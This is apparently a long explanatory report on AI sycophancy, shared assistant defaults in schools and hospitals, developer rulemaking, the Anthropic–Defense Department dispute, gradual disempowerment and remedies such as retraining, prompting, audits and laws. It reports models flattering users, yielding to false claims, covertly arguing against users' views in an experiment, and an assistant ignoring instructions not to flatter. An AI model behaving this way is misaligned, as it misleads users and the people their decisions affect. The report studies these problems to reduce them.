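Suppose an institution and the body that hears its appeals each get 10% of cases wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 1% of cases. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, that rises to 5.5%. If they always make the same mistakes, it is 10%, and appeals correct no errors. Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for institutions that share an assistant.

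Models from different companies do not all have the same defaults. In Klem and Peters' test, some models cleared both sides of a dispute of wrongdoing far more often than others. Schools that chose different suppliers could get quite different advice, but this variety is little help if a national education ministry buys one assistant for every school.

### Which values does one assistant express?

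*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus et al., 2025) examined the values Claude expressed in 308,210 conversations from one week in February 2025, excluding mainly factual ones. It found 3,307 different values, but five (helpfulness, professionalism, transparency, clarity and thoroughness) made up nearly 24% of all occurrences. The five values users stated most often made up only about 8% of occurrences of all the values users stated, based on the published frequencies.

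This comparison makes Claude look narrower than it was. The users were many different people, while Claude was one assistant doing much the same job for all of them. Huang and colleagues also counted users' values only when people stated them explicitly. In any case, Claude's most common values were mainly about good service, such as clarity, and hospitals that share those values can still disagree about ethical questions such as assisted dying.

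When Claude gave advice about relationships, it was especially likely to bring up "healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect". Few people object to mutual respect, but in a family that expects an adult son to put his parents' wishes first, talk of boundaries may sound like an outsider's morality. If Claude gives the son and his cousins the same advice, the family's customs could change without anyone having argued against them.

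Claude also adopted many of its users' values, for example expressing "authenticity" when they did. It strongly resisted users' values in only 3% of conversations, mostly when people asked for something likely to break Anthropic's rules. An assistant that adopts its users' values helps preserve the differences between them. Flattery and uniform defaults may therefore partly offset each other, although neither gives people much reason to examine their own views.

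The conversations took place nearly two years ago, mostly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A Claude model also labelled them, though human reviewers agreed with almost all of the labels they checked.

### Can a hidden slant change people's opinions?

Concentrated control over defaults would be especially dangerous if a developer could quietly move people's opinions by slanting an assistant's everyday answers. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this with 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. A chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

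This is good evidence that covert persuasion is harder than many people fear. One likely reason is that people seldom talk to a chatbot about any particular economic policy, so the covert version had few chances to persuade them, while the open conversation was entirely about the policy. If that explains the gap, a slant would have more effect on someone who consults an assistant about the same kind of question every week, as a head teacher might about discipline.

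A shift of 1 percentage point could also matter in a close vote. If a chatbot lowered support for a policy from 50.5% to 49.5%, the result would change. But this assumes that everyone uses the same chatbot, and that newspapers, campaigns and rival chatbots don't push opinion back.

The experiment also leaves out action distortion, in which people's actions stop reflecting their views. A head teacher who believes in second chances might still send parents a stern letter because the assistant wrote it that way. To measure this, researchers would have to compare the decisions and letters schools produce with differently configured assistants, rather than ask staff what they believe.

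### Who approves the rules?

Anyone at OpenAI can comment on the Model Spec or propose changes, and staff from various departments approve the final version. The public can read it and send comments but has no vote. OpenAI compares the Model Spec to a written constitution and the case law that interprets it. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, has described his company's draft code of conduct as a constitution of sorts, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026).

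The comparison with national constitutions is useful up to a point, because all these documents set out general principles that somebody has to apply to unforeseen cases. But a national constitution also limits the people in power, and independent courts can enforce it against them. AI companies write these rules for their models and can change them when they like, as OpenAI did in August 2026 and again in October.

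Institutions have long relied on unelected private authors. Doctors use commercial textbooks, for example, and this doesn't make their decisions illegitimate. Colleagues can check the same textbook and dispute what it recommends. But an assistant writes a new answer for each user, so a patient or parent who wants to challenge its advice may have nothing to examine unless the institution has kept a record.

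Published rules make accountability easier. OpenAI argues that they help people tell whether a behaviour is intended or a mistake. If the head teacher's assistant had simply praised the plan to expel the boy, his parents could point out that it had broken the developer's own rules. That might embarrass the company, but it wouldn't give the parents a right to an explanation or a new hearing. They would still have to hold the school responsible, and the school may not know why the assistant answered as it did.

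The precision of the rules also matters. In March, OpenAI wrote that if its only rule were "be helpful and safe", people would have no way to debate where the limits should be. In October, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* put more weight on judgement in situations that instructions don't cover. More capable models may well need this freedom, but it makes their behaviour harder for outsiders to predict. Mowshowitz finds the new version broadly similar to the old one, but complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. A school would especially want to know the default in cases like that of the boy with the knife.

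### The developer's own interests

OpenAI acknowledges its own interests in the Model Spec, whose goals include maintaining the company's "license to operate" as well as empowering users and preventing serious harm. A company that worries about lawsuits or hostile politicians may make its assistant vague on subjects where people need a frank answer.

OpenAI has also pledged to optimise replies for users' benefit rather than for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The pledge directly addresses engagement optimisation, but it lets OpenAI judge which time is beneficial. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a new feature that served a growth target, like the one OpenAI had in late 2025, broke the pledge.

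Inside an institution, the user is usually a member of staff. In a school, for example, the head teacher types the question and the school pays for the assistant, while the pupil in question has no contact with it. If a developer selects models that please their users, the assistants will tend to favour officials over the people those officials make decisions about. This bias would follow from sycophancy alone, without anyone at the developer intending it, and measures of user satisfaction would not reveal it.

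Depending on a provider also creates risks. Schmitz and Bryson warn that the provider could go bankrupt, lose interest in a product or neglect its security, and that a system a government depends on could be used for blackmail.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states have served people's interests partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that depends on its citizens' work and taxes has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content. As AI takes over more of this work, institutions need people less, and people lose some of their influence over them, even if no company imposes its values on anyone.

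Losses in one area can then speed up losses in another. For example, companies that earn more by automating can spend more on lobbying for rules that favour automation. This can happen even if each decision to use AI is sensible and no AI system seeks power.

Shared ethical defaults could make officials' own judgement less necessary. If schools routinely followed an assistant's advice about expulsions, a government might see little reason to keep paying for experienced head teachers with the authority to disagree. This reliance on the defaults calls for a different response from developers' power over them. Giving the public control over the defaults would reduce developers' power, but schools could rely just as heavily on a default that the public had chosen.

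The argument is a prediction, and much of it depends on AI replacing people rather than helping them. Citizens would still have votes and could elect governments that required humans, rather than AI, to make certain decisions. Kulveit and colleagues reply that these formal powers may weaken too, once institutions no longer depend on the people who hold them. A school that uses an assistant to prepare for a hearing still depends heavily on people.

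### Choosing and adjusting a default

Some default is unavoidable, because an assistant has to begin its answer somewhere. Refusing to discuss right and wrong would also be a default, and it would leave the head teacher's first instinct unchallenged. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI acknowledged that a single default could not suit all 500 million people then using ChatGPT each week. This is a good argument for offering users a choice, but it doesn't show that the developer should decide the options.

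OpenAI already lets users and developers override its assistant's defaults, but not its hard rules, which only the company can change. The assistant can adapt its tone to what a user seems to prefer, but should change how truthful or objective it is only on explicit instruction. An education authority could therefore tell its assistant to follow local policy and always set out the pupil's side.

The assistant might not follow its instructions reliably. In Naveed and Fain's test, it was much easier to add sycophancy to a model through instructions than to remove it. The institution and its staff are also the ones who can adjust the assistant, so a school could ask for one that defends its decisions, and the boy's parents would have no say.

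Public criticism gives outsiders some influence. Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions of OpenAI's Model Spec and objected that the company had dropped a section on loving humanity, which OpenAI treated as a matter of style. OpenAI has asked people where they disagree with the new version and says public feedback has led to many changes since 2024, but it still decides which objections to accept.

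### Asking the public to write the rules

For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for an AI assistant and vote on each other's suggestions. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform that identifies statements on which groups with different opinions agree. The researchers turned the most widely accepted statements into a constitution, trained a model on it and compared that model with one trained on a constitution written by Anthropic.

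About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and making the assistant accessible to people with disabilities. Despite these differences, the models trained on the two constitutions did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, people found them similarly helpful and harmless, and their political leanings were similar. The main difference was that the public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine kinds of social stereotype.

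Public input can therefore change a model without making it less useful, but the effects in this case were modest. The researchers did not test whether the public's model flattered people less. They also considerably influenced the result by choosing whom to invite, removing some statements and rewording others for use in training. Looking for agreement between groups leaves out the most divisive questions, so a developer would still have to settle many of those itself.

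In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in different countries how its models should behave. Their preferences mostly matched its Model Spec. Where they differed, OpenAI changed some passages and left others alone.

Asking people for rules may produce a less flattering assistant than asking them to rate replies. In Ibrahim and colleagues' last study, more than half of participants chose the sycophantic assistant after chatting with three assistants. The Americans who proposed rules for Anthropic's experiment wanted balance and objectivity. The two groups answered different questions, so the comparison is only suggestive. But somebody can enjoy hearing that they were right in a quarrel and still think, on reflection, that an assistant shouldn't tell everyone that they were right.

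### Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

In early 2026, the US Department of Defense openly rejected limits set by Claude's developer, Anthropic. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on prohibiting its use for mass surveillance of people in the United States and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. These restrictions applied to how the department could use Claude, not to the opinions Claude expressed to its users.

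In late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline to accept the defence department's terms, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the defence department six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would restrict military contractors' use of Claude. OpenAI reached an agreement with the department at about the same time.

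The department argued that Congress, the courts and elected leaders decide what the military may do, and that a private supplier should not have a veto. Voters can't remove Amodei as they can a president who misuses surveillance. The department also did not want to depend on a company that might object to a mission already under way.

Anthropic argued that current AI was not reliable enough to control weapons without human oversight, and that the law had not caught up with AI's ability to combine scattered, legally available data into a detailed picture of someone's life. It also maintained that a company may decide what to sell. On this view, Anthropic was not governing the military, because the department could still buy from another company.

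The department's argument about democratic authority supports its right to choose another supplier. Whether it also justifies penalising Anthropic is a separate question, which the company took to court in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend the supply-chain designation. These early rulings concerned how the government treated Anthropic, not whether the company's two restrictions were wise.

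Kulveit and colleagues' argument suggests why such restrictions might become more important. Governments that want to spy on their citizens or attack them have needed many people to cooperate, and some of those people have refused. If AI did the work, a developer's restrictions might be one of the few remaining obstacles. The restrictions could protect the public, but they would also give a handful of companies the power to refuse that thousands of soldiers and officials used to share.

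The dispute also shows that a large institution can contest a developer's limits. The department knew what the restrictions were, had lawyers to argue about them and could turn to a competitor. A single school has far less bargaining power, and the parents of an expelled boy have no contract with the developer.

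## Which remedies work, and what do they cost?

Developers can make assistants noticeably less sycophantic, but most of the evidence comes from tests of what models write. Few studies have checked whether users are better off.

### Retraining the model

Anthropic has published one of the more detailed accounts of retraining. It found that relationship conversations produced the most sycophancy, and that users pushed back in 21% of them, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Some users criticised Claude's first assessment, and others added a lot of one-sided detail. Anthropic wrote artificial conversations with the same patterns and had Claude produce two replies to each. A separate copy of Claude then graded how well the replies followed Claude's constitution. Anthropic used this training for Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview.

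Anthropic tested the new models on real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. It gave each model the first part of a conversation, with the earlier replies presented as the model's own, then graded what it wrote next. The test is difficult because Claude tends to stay consistent within a conversation. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance, and also improved on other topics. In one conversation, a user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 replied that the texts weren't clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

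Anthropic changed many other things between the two models, so it can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training data. The test also used only conversations that had already gone wrong, all from users who had chosen to send feedback. It therefore doesn't show how often Opus 4.7 flatters people in ordinary use, or whether its users treat their partners any better.

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it planned to test for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates early and publish known limitations with each update. Some independent evidence suggests that its next main model, GPT-5, was less sycophantic. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) tested three models for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Their estimates imply that the odds of a higher sycophancy score were almost five times as great for GPT-4o as for GPT-5. However,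 GPT-5 was one of the two graders and may have favoured its own style.

Developers could also build a limit on sycophancy into preference training. In their paper on RLHF, Shapira and colleagues derive the model that stays closest to the usual result of training without becoming more sycophantic than the model it started from:

minimise the difference from the usual RLHF model, subject to: sycophancy after training ≤ sycophancy before training

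In the earlier worked example, ordinary training raised the flattery rate from 30% to 76%. This rule would hold it at 30%. But it would do little for a model like OLMo 3, which already scored 84% for social sycophancy before preference training began.

A model can also improve on one kind of sycophancy but not on others. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers use the word for behaviours as different as agreeing with false claims and withholding criticism, and that remedies for one often don't work on another. Removing only the most obvious kind could make things worse. According to the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?*, people became sceptical of a chatbot that moved towards their opinion while complimenting them. When it moved without the compliments, they were less likely to notice, and many found it more authentic.

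### When a model becomes stubborn

An assistant that never gives way is unhelpful when the user is right. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested four small open models for two behaviours, dropping a correct answer because the user objected without giving a reason and correcting a wrong answer after seeing evidence. An example of the second is a model that credits a violin concerto to Tchaikovsky, then changes its answer to Max Bruch after reading a note that names him.

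Training one Llama model to resist pressure made it give way 33 percentage points less often on a fact-checking test, but also made it correct itself about 50 points less often when shown evidence. Training models to do both, resist pressure and correct themselves when shown evidence, worked better, although each of the four models still failed to improve on both in at least one of four tests.

Larger models show a similar pattern. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested how models answered factual questions after seeing a claim that contradicted their original answer. The claim came either from the user or from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook, and was correct for half of the questions. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also adopted the trustworthy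 source's answer only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Instructions not to be sycophantic tended to lower both rates.

In the same experiments, models followed a user's false belief about as often whether or not they were told that only an independent grader would see the answer. This casts some doubt on the idea that models flatter users to win their approval, though training on approval could still have caused the behaviour.

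*Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It finds that giving in and correcting mistakes go together when a model has too little space to finish reasoning. With enough space, they no longer go together, and self-correction becomes the larger effect. Some of the trade-off may therefore come from tests that cut replies short.

The paper recommends reporting both rates, and simple arithmetic shows why. If a is the share of answers that were right at first, a user's objection changes the model's accuracy by:

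(1 − a) × share of wrong answers corrected − a × share of right answers abandoned

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and abandons 10% of its right answers when challenged. If it also corrects 30% of its wrong answers, its accuracy falls by 2 percentage points. If it corrects 50% of them, its accuracy rises by 2 points. A test that counted only abandoned answers would give the same score in both cases.

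Telling a model not to be sycophantic can also bias it against the user. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on disputes between the user and another party. The instruction made GPT-4.1 favour the other party but hardly changed a small Qwen model, which still overwhelmingly sided with the user. A bias against the user could do serious harm to someone describing a violent partner.

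A more specific instruction seems to work better. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) had models consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. This reduced sycophancy to almost zero in their tests without making the models ignore good evidence. For example, if a user says it was fine to skip a friend's wedding, the model would first consider how it would respond to a user who said it was wrong. This should reduce the influence of the user's stated opinion, but it can't supply facts that the user left out.

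### Replacing ratings with later judgements

Cheng and colleagues want developers to look beyond short-term satisfaction to long-term social outcomes. In the wedding example, a company could ask the user a month later whether they had followed the advice, how the friendship was going and whether they regretted anything.

The company would need permission to contact users again and to link their answers to the original conversation. Many users would not reply, and by the time enough of them did, the company might have replaced the model. It would also have to assign users to different versions of the assistant at random, because friendships improve or break down for many reasons besides its advice.

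Regret would be a flawed measure even then. Someone might regret making an apology they owed, or be happy that they never made one. The friend could say more about whether the advice helped, but never agreed to take part.

Following up with users is feasible. Luettgau and colleagues measured people's well-being two to three weeks after a conversation, and Anthropic has proposed interviewing users some time after they receive guidance. Using the answers to train or select a model would be a further step. The product teams at Meta and Ash described earlier relied on faster signals such as hearts, annotators' judgements and return visits.

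### Changing how the conversation works

Users can reduce some kinds of sycophancy by asking a question instead of stating an opinion. Dubois and colleagues compared questions, such as "Is al dente pasta preferable to soft pasta?", with the same content written as statements. Sycophancy was close to zero for questions and 24 percentage points higher on their scale for statements. It was higher still when users said they were convinced.

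The team then tested ways of handling statements. The table, calculated from the team's published estimates, shows how each one changed the odds of a higher sycophancy score.

| Remedy | Odds compared with no remedy |
|---|---|
| Telling the model not to be sycophantic | 54% |
| Having the model turn the statement into a question before answering | 38% |
| Having another model write the question and pass it on | 19% |

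Rewriting a prompt as a question can hide the user's opinion, but it probably helps less with personal conflicts, because a one-sided story usually still reveals that opinion. The Reddit posters in the 2025 audit were already asking whether they had been in the wrong, and the models still told them they were not at fault about half the time.

An even simpler trick is to make the model begin its reply with "wait a minute". Stanford University reports that Cheng's team found this made models more critical, but gives no figures. A more critical model isn't necessarily fairer, as GPT-4.1's bias against users shows. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* mentions other tactics users report, such as asking again, requesting alternatives and rewriting the assistant's instructions. All of these depend on the user already suspecting flattery.

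Few trials have tested redesigned assistants on people. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) examines a randomised trial of an assistant that guided people's reflection on their careers. People who used the assistant ended up more doubtful and less committed to their plans than those who completed the same programme as a written journal. This could help or harm them, depending on how good their plans were.

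The assistant also didn't follow some of its instructions. Its developers had told it not to flatter people and to challenge them gently, but it praised them in half of its turns and almost never challenged them. It did obey rules that were easy to check, such as a limit on the length of replies. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how people would respond to an assistant that challenged them.

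Checking replies one at a time may not be enough either. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes an assistant that prepared people to negotiate and affirmed them almost twice as often as human mediators did. A second AI reviewed every message but rejected only 2.6% of them, because the problem was that approval built up over the conversation. The researchers then rewrote the instructions and made the reviewer stricter, so that it intervened in 22.2% of messages.

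This reduced the excessive affirmation, and people still became more confident about negotiating. Their trust in the assistant did not rise significantly, although it had in the first study. Less affirmation may have reduced the gain in trust, but the two studies' trust results might not differ significantly.

Some researchers want assistants to argue with users more openly. Winecoff (2025), in *Artificial Sweeteners*, discusses a proposal for "antagonistic AI", which would use methods from therapy and debate to challenge people who had agreed to it. She warns that people may stop using an assistant that constantly argues with them. In their paper on warning labels, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest a gentler alternative, where the assistant interviews users to help them think through a situation before it validates their view.

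Ghosh and colleagues would go further and move much of AI away from chatbots to specialised tools, with sliders, simulations or other controls that let users see how a result depends on what they enter. A tool that calculates a drug dose from a patient's weight, for example, leaves little room for flattery. It is harder to see how such controls would help with personal questions, such as whether to apologise to a sister. For those, Ghosh and colleagues suggest that chatbots offer several perspectives instead of one answer. They also accept that conversation is useful for some people, such as language learners and people with certain disabilities. They did not test whether any of these designs improves users' judgement.

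### What would users and companies lose?

The clearest drawback of making assistants less sycophantic is that conversations become less comforting. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt better after talking to the sycophantic assistant than after talking to the neutral or challenging one, and found the conversations more helpful. But their emotional well-being over the trial was no better. Reducing flattery therefore seems to do the average user no lasting harm.

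This may not hold for people in acute distress, who were not the focus of the trial. Someone who has just lost a parent and wonders whether they visited often enough may need kindness more than a balanced assessment. An assistant can acknowledge their grief without declaring that they did everything right. Training an assistant to treat all reassurance as flattery would be a mistake.

A franker assistant may also sound more authoritative than it should. An assistant that says "you were selfish" instead of "you did nothing wrong" is still judging a quarrel after hearing one side. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on a model's answers when it expressed doubt in the first person, so admitting uncertainty may help. In the wedding example, the assistant could say that the friend was probably hurt but it doesn't know what she had expected.

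Companies that cut flattery also risk losing customers, as the complaints about GPT-5 suggested. A rule that applied to every company would reduce the disadvantage of going first, although users could still switch to models they run on their own computers.

### Why labels and a choice of style may not be enough

Warnings can change what people think of an assistant without changing its influence on them. The labels Ibrahim and colleagues tested slightly lowered people's trust in a flattering chatbot's integrity (d of about −0.17) and their intention to use it again (between −0.11 and −0.15). But even the most severe label, which included a warning that such flattery harms relationships and well-being, didn't reliably change how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

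The experiment doesn't completely rule out a small benefit. The team had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would be large enough to matter. For the severe label, the confidence interval excludes a benefit of that size for repair intention, but perceived rightness could have fallen by as much as 0.20. Even a reduction of 0.20 would be small compared with the difference of about 0.6 between flattered and criticised participants in Cheng and colleagues' live chats.

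One possible reason is that labels address what people think of the chatbot on reflection, while flattery works through their feelings. Participants felt just as understood and cared for with a label as without one. People may also accept that flattery affects others but doubt that it affects them.

In another study by the same team, 54.6% of participants chose the flattering assistant. The team concludes that offering users a choice of styles is unlikely to be enough, and that prevention will depend mainly on changing the models.

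### Laws and audits

Much of the law most relevant to sycophancy concerns companion chatbots, children or severe harm. California's SB 243, as passed in 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is AI if users might otherwise mistake it for a person. Operators must also have a procedure for messages about suicide and remind users they know to be minors to take breaks. These duties could help someone in a crisis, but the law doesn't limit how often a chatbot may take a user's side. The label experiment suggests that telling adults a chatbot is AI will do little to reduce its influence.

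A New York bill, S9051B, prohibits AI companions from using features considered unsafe for minors. Such rules can restrict engagement hooks that a label would leave in place, but they don't cover adults who ask a general assistant about a divorce. In Ibrahim and colleagues' studies, the effects of flattery were not concentrated among people with weak social ties or unusually high trust in AI, so protecting only vulnerable groups would leave out many affected people.

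The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. The ban might cover a companion chatbot that pressures a suicidal user to stay online. An assistant that is slightly too agreeable when users describe their family quarrels would probably fall below the harm threshold, even if the total harm across thousands of quarrels were large.

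In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for humanlike AI that addressed emotional dependence more directly. They would have required providers to assess how dependent users had become and to intervene when users showed signs of addiction. This could catch heavy use, but a user who isn't dependent can still get bad advice in a single conversation. Companies would also have to monitor people's most private conversations closely to assess dependence.

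Cheng and colleagues propose that regulators require sycophancy audits before a model's release. Dan Jurafsky, the senior author of their study, told Stanford University that sycophancy is a safety issue that "needs regulation and oversight". Regulators could build on existing tests, several of which are listed in Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy*, including SycEval and DarkBench. *AI Sycophancy* also says that leading developers disclose little about their systems, which makes the causes of sycophancy harder to study.

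An audit for sycophancy should include cases where the user is right as well as cases where the user is wrong, and check whether the model changes its answer when given good evidence. Auditors would also need to test the consumer app, since a model can be more sycophantic there than through the API.

An audit before release would go out of date if the company then changed the system prompt or added a memory feature. Regulators could require new tests after major changes and keep some of the questions secret so that developers couldn't train for them. Regulators would still have to decide how much sycophancy to allow, and there is no accepted standard for personal advice.

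### Practices inside institutions

Institutions can act before better models or laws arrive. A common suggestion is that staff form their own view before they consult AI. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes two related approaches to reducing overreliance. Cognitive forcing makes people stop and think, for example by asking for their answer before showing them the machine's. Evaluative AI presents evidence for and against different options and leaves the conclusion to the user.

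Some evidence supports this kind of design. *Is That Clear?* summarises research in which systems that prompted people to deliberate reduced their reliance on bad advice but were less well liked. Adding explanations helped less, because explanations could make people more willing to accept wrong recommendations as well as right ones. People also relied less on bad advice when they had more to gain from checking it.

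In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, shifted their estimates towards the AI's whether or not it was accurate, and time pressure strengthened the effect. Recording an estimate before seeing the AI's would at least show how far the AI had moved it. The study did not test that practice, however, and a hospital that adopted it would need to give staff enough time for it.

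Forming a view before consulting an assistant protects people from adopting its opinion, but if they reveal that view, a sycophantic assistant can simply agree with it. Staff should therefore write their view down and keep it out of the prompt. The head teacher in the earlier example could record a provisional decision about the boy with the knife and, without revealing it, ask the assistant for the strongest reasons for and against expulsion. A colleague could ask the same question from the boy's side, and the school could keep both answers with its records for any appeal.

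These steps follow from the experiments on framing and overreliance, but schools and hospitals would still need to test whether they improve decisions. A school could try them with a randomly chosen half of its disciplinary panels, then ask reviewers who don't know which panels used them to judge each panel's reasons.
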